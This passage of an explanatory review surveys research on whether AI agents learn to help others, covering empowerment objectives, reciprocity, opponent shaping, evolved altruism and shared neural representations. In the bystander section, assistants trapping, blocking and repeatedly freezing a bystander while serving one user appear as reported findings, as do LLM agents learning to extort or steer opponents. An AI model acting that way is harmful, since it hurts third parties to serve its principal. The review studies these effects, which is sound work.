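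Helping also required little sacrifice. The foraging partner had no apples of its own to give up, so c, the helper's loss in the condition w·b > c, was close to zero. The experiment shows that an agent can find useful ways to help without knowing the other's goal, but it does not measure how much the agent would give up to help.

### When more influence means more reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues studied when empowering people also helps them get what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), they trained assistants to maximise effective empowerment. Their method predicts future states with and without the person's current action. The assistant earns more reward when including the action improves the prediction, since this suggests that the action affects what happens next.

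They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, with a program that imitated human players in place of the person. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the person's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The reward-inferring assistant did worse than the random one, which fits the concern that a wrong guess can be worse than none. The empowering assistant also came first in the two other kitchens, though by smaller margins. In one of them, it followed the person's lead by waiting for them to put an onion into an empty pot and then adding another, although a second pot was nearly full and might have been quicker to finish.

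Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem connecting effective empowerment E to the person's average reward J:

√E ≤ (β/e)·J.

Here e is about 2.72, and β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones. Rearranging this gives J ≥ (e/β)·√E, so empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. With E = 0.16 and β = 5.4, for example, J must be at least about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

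- The person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world.
- The person can eventually reach any state. The proof treats her long-run position as independent of where she starts, so it doesn't cover accidents that nobody can undo.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often.
- The assistant looks very far ahead.

Over a long enough horizon, a single action has little effect on where the person ends up, but it still predicts where that will be because it shows what she wants. In this limit, the theorem's empowerment therefore measures how much her actions reveal about her goal as well as how much influence they have.

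The assumption about goals is the hardest to accept, because hardly anyone who wants a clean room cares where each speck of dust lies. The theorem also concerns an average over all possible goals, so an assistant could satisfy it while making one person's actual goal harder to reach. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from having children.

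### Empowering programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

Empower builds its training examples from existing code. A language model estimates the probability of each piece of code given what came before. Empower multiplies these probabilities together and ends the suggestion before the product falls below 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the researchers choose. With η = 0.32, the limit is about 0.8. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", and the next pieces are "range" with probability 0.95, an opening bracket with 0.98, and "n" with 0.4. The products are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.37, so the assistant learns to suggest the first two pieces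 and leave the programmer to choose how many times the loop runs.

Ellis and colleagues connect this to effective empowerment by showing that the entropy of a person's next action limits how much that action can influence the future. If what she will type next is easy to predict, typing it gives her little influence, so she loses little by leaving it to the assistant. But an action that is hard to predict can also have little influence. Her choice of a variable name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. Empower also never checks whether a suggestion leaves her with more options, so it only loosely maximises empowerment.

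One assistant trained this way, using a method called Empower, more than doubled the share of problems that a simulated programmer solved, compared with the best alternative. The same language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, generated the training programs and simulated the programmer, which could have favoured Empower. However, Empower also outperformed the alternatives when a different model simulated the programmer.

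Eighteen people then tried both Empower, this time with η = 4, and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 pieces of code at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. Ellis and colleagues report p = 0.015, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.03.

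| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People accepted a higher share of Empower's suggestions than of the untrained model's, but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with about 21. They also deleted less of what they had accepted, although Empower's suggestions were about half as long. Empower may have helped mainly by interrupting people less. To find out whether empowerment contributed, researchers would have to compare Empower with another trained assistant that makes equally short and infrequent suggestions.

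### Influence over the wrong things

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not anyone could want it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this can go wrong. In their example, a person has three steps and four possible goals, and an assistant can give her one of two interfaces:

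- The first lets her flip any one of seven useless switches at each step, or do nothing. She has eight choices at each of three steps, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. She can't reach any of her goals.
- The second lets her reach any of the four goals. She can do so at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes 13 possible histories and log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the useless switches. Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if she ignores the switches, because it counts only the influence she uses. But if she started flipping them because she had nothing else to do, it would count that influence too.

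In another of their examples, an interface consistently gives people the wrong outcome. Suppose someone rewires the woman's lift so that each button takes her to a different room from the one on its label. Her actions still determine where she goes, so mutual information doesn't change, but she never gets where she wants unless she works out the new wiring.

A more direct approach is to measure whether people could attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed giving AI agents an objective based on human power. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the assistant considers each goal that a person might have, estimates the probability C that she would attain it if she tried, and calculates

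power = log₂(sum of C^ζ over all goals).

With ζ = 2, one certain goal contributes 1 to the sum, while two goals with a 50% chance each contribute only 0.25 apiece, so reliable options count for more. The useless switches contribute nothing. The assistant still doesn't have to know which goal the person has, but someone has to list the possible goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, the condition most favorable to agreement. Even there, ranking situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with power gave only roughly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

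How far ahead an assistant looks also matters. A locked cupboard of bleach limits what a toddler can do, so an assistant that looked only one minute ahead might unlock it. One that looked further ahead would have a reason to keep it locked, because poisoning would leave the toddler with far fewer options.

### The bystander

A more serious objection is that helping one person may disempower others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) puts an assistant in a small grid with two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Each person walks to a goal, and then a new goal appears somewhere else. The assistant can move boxes that block the way. The researchers trained it to help the user and then measured what happened to the bystander.

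Yang and colleagues say an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment over the whole run than with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective includes the bystander's empowerment. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

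| The assistant can | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was large with the two stronger assistants but not significant with the two weaker ones. Harm did not always increase with capability, though. The rate fell from 56% to 31% when the empowering assistant no longer needed to stand next to the boxes, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

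The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goals never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought no reward.

When helping with the user's goal, the assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation of the user's future already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If this explanation is right, that assumption protected the bystander, rather than any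 concern for it in the objective.

Because the definition counts any loss, however small, a rate near 50% could arise even if the assistant helped the bystander as often as it did harm. In the freezing case, the random assistant used as a baseline sometimes freezes the bystander too, which makes it easier to beat and may partly explain the 27%. Neither point accounts for the 96%, since the goal-directed assistant left bystanders worse off than random freezing did in nearly every layout.

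Empowerment is also not always the less harmful objective. In another set of 110 layouts, where people had to pick up a key before they could use a goal, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

In those 106 layouts, Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, it increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward overall and the user earned less.

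The original assistants gave the bystander's empowerment zero weight, which is enough to cause harm when two people share a small space. Suppose an action gives the user 0.1 bits of empowerment and takes 2 bits from the bystander. An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment will choose that action. If its designers add a weight on the bystander's empowerment that exceeds 0.1/2, or 0.05, relative to the user's, the assistant will refrain, so even a small weight would prevent such lopsided trades.

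Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Their method requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. A simple sum ignores inequality, as added benevolence did in Clean Up. Heitzig and Potham therefore want an agent's objective to combine many people's power while penalising inequality and risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar approach, also based on the goals people might have.

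Like the agents that estimated others' rewards, these assistants learned how to help, but their designers chose whom to help, what counted as help and how much it mattered. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an assistant that minimises someone's empowerment, and that a government could use such an assistant against its political opponents.

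## Groups trained or evolved without a reward for helping

The simulated agents in the last three sections helped because their designers had made another agent's hunger, gains or options count during training. Without this, w in the condition w·b > c is zero, so helping can spread only if something else replaces w. In the experiments below, the replacement is usually the prospect that the partner will repay the help, or the chance that the recipient is a copy of the helper.

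### Why independent learners defect

The simplest approach is to train several agents at once and let each treat the others as part of its surroundings, as Leibo and colleagues did with their Gathering agents. They then matched agents from peaceful worlds against agents from violent ones and used the average rewards to fill in the four payoffs R, P, S and T. Most of the Gathering worlds that turned out to be social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent earned more reward by firing than by staying peaceful, even against an aggressive rival, because two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other and each got some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got no such time.

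Both agents would do better if neither fired, so why doesn't learning lead there? In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, where c = 1 and b = 3, cooperating can pay an agent only by changing what its partner does later. If the partner cooperates in the next round because of it, the agent gains 3 points one round later. When later rewards count for a fraction γ of immediate ones, cooperating is worthwhile if 3γ > 1, or in general if

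γ·b > c.

Here γ takes the place of w, and cooperation is the better choice once γ exceeds one third. But the calculation assumes a partner that reciprocates, and neither agent does at the start of training. New agents act more or less at random, so cooperating only loses a point, and both agents learn to stop cooperating before either learns to reciprocate.

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) notes that a learner cooperates when its partner is a fixed program playing tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But two learners trained together often end up defecting against each other, although better equilibria exist.

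### Learners that anticipate learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each agent a way to take its partner's learning into account. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent, named after the paper's initials, assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step Δθ² that increases V², and tries to increase its own reward after that step, which is approximately

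V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² · ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The symbol ∇₂V¹ describes how agent 1's reward changes as the partner's policy changes, so the second term measures how much the partner's next learning step will help or hurt agent 1. The term is negative if agent 1 always cooperates, because the partner learns to exploit it, and positive if agent 1 returns cooperation and punishes defection, because the partner then learns to cooperate.

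In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting, even when they could calculate exactly how each change in policy would affect their rewards. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues write that such agents "learn to cooperate out of self-interest", and the formula supports this. If the partner can't affect agent 1's reward, ∇₂V¹ is zero and the second term disappears, so the agent has no reason to help.

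A LOLA agent tries to shape its partner's learning but assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner that won't shape it in return. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when both agents use LOLA. LOLA also requires each agent to have its partner's policy or estimate it from behaviour.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the second-order derivatives that LOLA requires. It uses sequence models, networks that take a long history as input, so that an agent can respond to signs of learning in its partner's past actions.

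In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) then removed the special machinery for anticipating learning. Their agents are also sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights. Each game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed player with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

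Trained this way, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. The agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed players, and also when the researchers kept the fixed players but told each agent at the start who its partner was. The agents apparently had to learn to infer a partner's strategy from its behaviour before cooperation could develop.

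Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed players, and it learned to find the best response to each one within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the partner's best option while keeping most of the gains for itself.

Suppose an extortioner, under the payoffs above, cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. By cooperating, the partner gives up 1 point but gains an expected 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points in the next round, so a partner that adapts will always cooperate. It then averages 1.8 points per round, while the extortioner averages 3.4.

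Finally, the researchers had two extortioners play each other. Each tried to exploit the other and so pushed it to cooperate more, first within games and then through training, until both were cooperating.

Help of this kind should stop when the partner cannot repay it. Some fixed players cooperate about equally often whatever the agent does. The best response to them is to defect, and the agents had learned to find best responses. Cooperation in the last round would be little evidence of care, even though no one can repay it. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because, for networks this small, that is close enough to an endless game, so an agent that cooperated to the end might have failed to learn that the end was coming.

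### Language models trained on their own payoffs

Language models have an advantage over these small networks because they have already learned cooperative habits from human text and later training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those habits survive when reinforcement learning rewards each model only for its own payoff. The experiments used two games about dividing items and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it.

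In one of the division games, each player says how many hats, books and balls it wants, and each item is worth either 1 or 10 to it. If the players ask for more than there is, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats, ten books and no balls. Ann values each hat at 10 and each book at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. A cooperative player asks only for the items it values highly, while a greedy player asks for everything.

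| Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperative | cooperative | 100 | 100 |
| greedy | cooperative | 105 | 50 |
| cooperative | greedy | 50 | 105 |
| greedy | greedy | 55 | 55 |

If Ann leaves the books to Ben, she loses 5 points and he gains 50. Even a slight prospect of Ben returning the favor would justify that, since γ would only have to exceed 0.1. But when Piche and colleagues trained several open language models with a standard method, the models' average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. In the third game, players could send messages about how much they valued a pile of coins, but this didn't prevent the decline.

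This is the retraining test described at the start of this report, and the models' cooperative habits failed it. If those habits included any concern for the partner, it was too weak or shallow to survive training on a selfish reward.

Piche and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without training it on these games. It was so cooperative that the trained greedy agents could exploit it. This cooperation reflects the model's earlier training on human text and instructions, so it isn't evidence that concern emerges when agents learn by interacting with one another.

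To train models that would cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method related to LOLA. An ordinary learner scores an action only by its own advantage A, meaning how much better things went than it expected. Advantage Alignment instead uses, for agent 1 at time t,

A¹(t) + β·γ·S·A²(t), where S = γ·A¹(t−1) + γ²·A¹(t−2) + …

S summarises how well agent 1 has been doing recently, and β sets the strength of the added term. The factor β·γ·S is effectively a weight w on the partner's advantage, and its sign changes with S.

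Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, and an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner. If agent 1's last two advantages were both +1, S is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the weight is about 1.54. The action then scores −1 + 1.54 = 0.54, so training makes it more likely. If the last two advantages were both −1, the action scores −2.54 and training makes it much less likely.

Models trained in this way cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a greedy learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation instead.

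The designers partly built in this reciprocity by including the partner's advantage in the learning rule. The rule also gives the model less reason to help a partner who is doing badly if the model has been doing badly too, and a caring agent would not behave this way. In all three games, both players can reward and punish each other over several rounds, so the games can't show how the models would treat someone who has nothing to offer or whom they will never meet again.

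Anticipating how a partner learns doesn't always produce cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers trained language-model agents to influence how other agents learned. In some repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents steered their opponents towards outcomes that maximised the trained agents' own payoffs. In others, including a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, they steered them towards outcomes that benefited both.

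### Mixed rewards in training, selfish rewards afterwards

Baker took another route to reciprocity, changing the rewards during training and removing the changes for the test. In each training episode, a program divided the agents into random groups. Each agent's reward was a weighted mixture of its own score and those of the others in its group, with new random weights every episode. Agents received only noisy information about these relationships, and each had its own level of uncertainty. In the test, every agent was rewarded only for its own score and received this information without noise.

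An agent that doesn't know whether its partner shares its rewards has a reason to watch how cooperatively the partner behaves and respond accordingly.

In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so if w exceeds 0.5, the agent gains from cooperating whatever its partner does. Under the published training settings, the program put two agents in the same group half the time. If it drew each agent's weights on itself and on its partner independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's weight on its partner was more than half its weight on itself in three quarters of those cases. Each agent would then have had a built-in reason to cooperate in about three out of eight episodes.

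Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to always defect. Those trained with mixed rewards cooperated with each other when tested, and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained with greater uncertainty began cooperating sooner. Reciprocity never appeared when teammates always shared rewards equally and agents knew exactly who their teammates were.

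The agents showed restraint towards the program that always cooperates, even though it never retaliates and a perfectly selfish player would exploit it. This might look like concern, but it could equally be a habit from training, where most partners would have punished defection. Weis and colleagues' agents had regularly met fixed players, so they had more opportunity to learn which partners they could safely exploit. Further training on purely selfish rewards would not show which explanation is right, since it tends to remove both habits and emergent care.

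Baker also tested whether agents could use reputation. In each round, two of three agents played while the third watched. In the test, one agent only watched until the final round, when it played against a program that had either always cooperated or always defected. The agent usually did what the program had done to others. It would not meet the program again, but it couldn't know that because agents never saw how long an episode would last. Its cooperation in the final round may therefore have been an attempt to build a good reputation.

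In a different game, Oasis, three agents had to eat to survive, but there was only enough food for two. Agents could also attack one another. Those trained with mixed rewards tended to form a pair that kept the third away from the food, and in some conditions a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. These agents earned higher average rewards and died less often than selfishly trained agents, whose deaths were spread fairly evenly. The pair cooperated with each other but were hostile to the outsider, much as Asada expected of groups whose members stay in step with one another.

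Baker's training rewards included concern for others, though the final objective did not. Nobody programmed tit-for-tat or told two agents to join forces, so the reciprocity and the teams were emergent in form. But both depended on a period in which agents could be rewarded directly for helping others.

### Altruism between relatives

Natural selection can favour help that the recipient never returns. The biologist William Hamilton showed that an altruistic behaviour spreads when

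r·b > c.

Here c is the fitness the altruist loses by helping, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their genetic relatedness. Roughly, r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genes as the altruist. It replaces w because a gene for helping can spread when the help lets other carriers of the gene survive and reproduce.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots in groups of eight. Each robot's genes were the 33 connection strengths of its small neural network. The robots pushed food items to a white wall. One output of the network determined whether a robot kept the fitness points for an item or gave them up. If it gave them up, the other seven robots shared a larger or smaller reward. Robots that scored more points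 had more offspring, whose genes the program mixed and mutated.

The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. In one treatment, each group contained seven copies of one robot and a single copy of another, which gives r = 0.75. Suppose keeping an item is worth 1 point and sharing it gives the other seven robots 4 points in total. If one of the seven clones shares, six of the seven recipients are its copies, and they receive about 3.4 of the 4 points. If the eighth robot shares, it has no copies to benefit. Averaged over all eight possible sharers, the sharer's copies receive 3 points for each point it gives up, which is r·b = 0.75 × 4, so sharing should spread.

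In another treatment, relatedness (r) was 0.25 and the others gained only 1.33 points (b) for each point a robot gave up. The product r·b was about 0.33, less than the 1 point given up, so sharing should die out.

Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), evolving 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever r exceeded c/b and rare whenever r was lower. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of one half and varied widely between populations, as expected when selection favours neither choice.

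The robots had no memory of past encounters and couldn't recognise individuals, so none of this sharing was reciprocity. It depended almost completely on relatedness. Even in a treatment where each point a robot gave up brought the others 100 points, unrelated robots shared almost nothing.

A robot's network does not distinguish relatives from strangers, so a robot that evolved to share among clones would presumably keep sharing if moved into a group of strangers, at least until selection removed the behaviour. The published experiments did not test this. Even if the robot kept sharing, it would show unconditional generosity rather than care, because its sensors carry no information about how other robots are faring. It would share as readily with a robot that had collected plenty of food as with one that had none.

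*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar pattern in simulated robots, again without memory. Robots paired with clones evolved to help. Those paired with random partners actively avoided helping, since they helped less than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partner.

In an earlier study by Waibel's group, ten robots could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. According to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it, while a large one earned a point for every robot in the group. Related robots evolved to push the large tokens. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots concentrated on the small ones, but that robots did evolve to push large tokens together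 when the arena contained only large tokens, which made working together in each robot's own interest.

### Evolving an inner reward

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that evolved a motive, rather than a behaviour as Waibel's robots did. Each agent learned by reinforcement during its lifetime. Its reward was the apples it ate, less any penalties, plus the output of a small "reward network". This network received a running total of each player's recent rewards, in which an apple's value halved after about 27 steps. Evolution adjusted the network's weights, so another agent's meal could raise an agent's own reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. The designers did not set the initial weights to favour any of these outcomes.

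Wang and colleagues used Clean Up and the harvesting game described earlier. They drew groups of five from a population of 50 and compared several ways of forming groups and selecting reward networks.

| Reward network | Partners | Selection of the reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | random | none | no apples in Clean Up, about 400 in the harvesting game |
| one per agent | random | by the agent's own score | no better in Clean Up, somewhat better in the harvesting game |
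| one per agent | similarly cooperative agents | by the agent's own score | high scores in both |
| same one for all five | random | by the group's total score | high scores in both |

Concern for others did not evolve to any useful extent when agents had random partners and were selected for individual success. This fits Hamilton's rule, because relatedness (r) between random partners is close to zero. An agent that cleans the river for strangers makes their reward networks more likely to spread and its own less likely.

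Grouping cooperative agents together has much the same effect as relatedness, because it makes those who receive help more likely to be helpers themselves. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, grouping worked only when agents also had reward networks. But the researchers chose the measure of cooperativeness themselves, which in Clean Up was how much an agent had recently cleaned.

In the last version, all five agents shared the same reward network, which was selected according to how many points the whole group earned. These agents did about as well as those given Hughes and colleagues' hand-written aversion to inequality. In Clean Up, the evolved network seems simply to have rewarded each agent when other agents were rewarded. The harvesting game produced a more complicated network with weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have helped keep agents from taking too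 many apples.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an evolved positive w. The agents value one another's rewards directly, whether or not anyone repays them. They should therefore help a player that can eat but can't clean, or one they will never meet again. Wang and colleagues didn't test either prediction. All the players in their experiments could clean, and all had the same reward network, so the agents never played with a partner that had different motives.

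How much of this concern is emergent depends on whether we look at the agents' rewards or the rule used to select them. The researchers didn't write a positive weight for others into the rewards, but they built concern for others into the selection rule by choosing reward networks for the group's total score, which measures everyone's welfare. They also gave the networks direct access to the other agents' rewards.

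### What a high score measures

Most of these studies judge cooperation partly by how many points agents earn. The Melting Pot contest did this on a larger scale, with 23 teams entering agents in a suite of social games. The organisers tested the entries in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, alongside agents the teams had not trained. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the results to examine whether the highest-scoring entries had the best social abilities.

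The organisers had labelled each scenario with its social demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels, leaving out duplicates and those that were not associated with lower scores. For each entry, they estimated an ability for each demand and a "base chance" of doing well when a demand is absent. Their model predicts the entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand and the base chance if it doesn't.

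An invented example shows why a high score can be misleading. Entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 in reciprocity, while entry B has a base chance of 0.85 and an ability of 0.9. In a scenario that requires only reciprocity, the model predicts 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37 for A and 0.85⁶ × 0.9 = 0.34 for B. A scores higher despite being worse at reciprocity because its base chance is higher.

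Tešić and colleagues found something similar in the real entries. High scorers had higher base chances, meaning they did particularly well where the scenario made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocating, following conventions and behaving well towards newcomers. The winning entry used hand-written rules for particular games.

The ability estimates are rough because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios and the model did not account for differences between the games' physical environments. The model also made poor predictions for several entries, so the researchers left those entries out of the comparison of abilities.

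Even a reliable estimate would be little evidence of care, because the contest score counts only what the tested agents earn. A high "reciprocity" ability means that an entry earns well in scenarios where reciprocity is needed. To measure concern for others, the organisers would also have to record what the other agents gained and include partners who could do nothing in return.

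## How trained networks represent self and other

Two agents that behave alike may work differently inside. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network while it acts, so they can check whether it processes another agent's situation with the same units it uses for its own. Asada and Millidge both expect empathy to develop from this kind of overlap.

At any moment, a network's activity is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Suppose that when an agent gets hungrier, the activity of its network's first unit rises twice as much as that of the second. This two-to-one proportion is the direction in which the network represents the agent's own hunger. The network uses the same direction for a partner's hunger if that hunger changes the two units in the same proportion, and a separate direction if it changes only a third unit.

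Researchers have three main ways of testing for overlap:

- They can compare activations. They show the network two matched scenes, one about itself and one about its partner, and calculate the mean squared difference between the activities. If two units have activities of 0.2 and 0.8 in one scene and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, the difference is (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16. Identical activity gives 0.
- They can train a simple classifier to read the agent's own state from its activity, then apply it to the partner's state. If it still works without retraining, the network encodes both in a similar way.
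- They can use ablation to silence the common units or directions, since a network may carry information that it never uses.

Even complete overlap between a network's representations of self and other would not reveal w, the weight an agent gives to another's outcome. The network could represent its own pain and another agent's pain in the same way, and a later layer could use that signal to produce either a rescue or an attack.

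### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the overlap into their agents. Each agent has a network that takes in the scene, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and gives a probability for each possible move. The agent improves its guess by asking what goal would have made it act as the other player did:

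1. It watches the other player move.
2. It runs its own network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped.
3. It adjusts the guessed goal to make the observed move more probable, usually ten times per step.
4. It uses the new guess to choose its own next move.

For example, if the other player walks past two red coins to reach a blue one, the agent will probably infer that the player is collecting blue coins.

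Raileanu and colleagues tested this in a game with coins of three colours. Each player had a colour that its partner couldn't see. Both received the same reward, calculated by squaring the number of coins the pair collected in each colour, adding the squares for the two players' colours and subtracting the square for the third. If the pair collected four coins of one player's colour, three of the other's and one of the third, each player got 16 + 9 − 1 = 24 points. The agents that used their own policies to infer goals learned to take more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Two other kinds of agent correctly predicted their partner's next move about half the time but never learned to tell their partner's colour from the third.

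The method also helped, but less, in a game where one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. An agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to infer much about a partner in either role.

In a third game, two players competed for ingredients, with only enough for one to finish its recipe. Agents that inferred their rival's goal won about 75–80% of games against agents that didn't, and lost 15–20%. The same procedure therefore helped agents both cooperate with a partner and beat a rival. Even the cooperative games did not require any concern for the partner, since both players received the same reward.

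These agents receive their own goal and the other's goal through separate inputs, so they can use the same parts of the network for both without confusing the two. Baraglia's helping system lacked this separation and could grasp the ball for itself when it should have handed it over.

### Activity that two brains have in common

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), Weizhe Hong's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for activity that rises and falls together in two separate brains. This differs from one brain using the same neurons for itself and for another, although people may call both "shared".

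The researchers fitted pairs of mice with miniature microscopes and recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps regulate social behaviour. Let X and Y be the recordings from the two mice. The analysis finds a weighting u of the first mouse's neurons and a weighting v of the second's that maximise

cov(Xu, Yv),

with the lengths of u and v fixed at 1. The covariance is high when the two weighted sums rise and fall together. The analysis then looks for further pairs of weightings at right angles to those already found. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as a shared dimension only if the match was stronger than almost all the matches they got by shifting one recording in time.

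Pairs of mice shared several dimensions of neural activity while they interacted and none when a solid divider separated them. The shared activity accounted for about 30% of the variation in inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, and about 5% in excitatory neurons. Some of it reflected the partner's behavior, even when that behavior was unrelated to the mouse's own movements.

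Shared activity was greatest in the pairs of mice that fought most, and attacking was one of the behaviours most closely associated with it. Shared activity therefore wasn't a sign of goodwill. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mice pay closer attention to each other when they fight.

Researchers trained pairs of artificial agents, each with its own network of 256 units. An "explorer" earned reward for visiting new tiles, and a "chaser" earned reward for colliding with it. The researchers also trained comparison agents without the collision reward or any view of their partner. A classifier could tell whether the partner was approaching or escaping from the activity of the chasing and fleeing agents, but not from that of the comparison agents. The chasing and fleeing agents also developed shared dimensions, while the comparison agents had almost none, even when they could see their partner.

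When Zhang and colleagues removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity, it collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed further away. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen variation had no significant effect.

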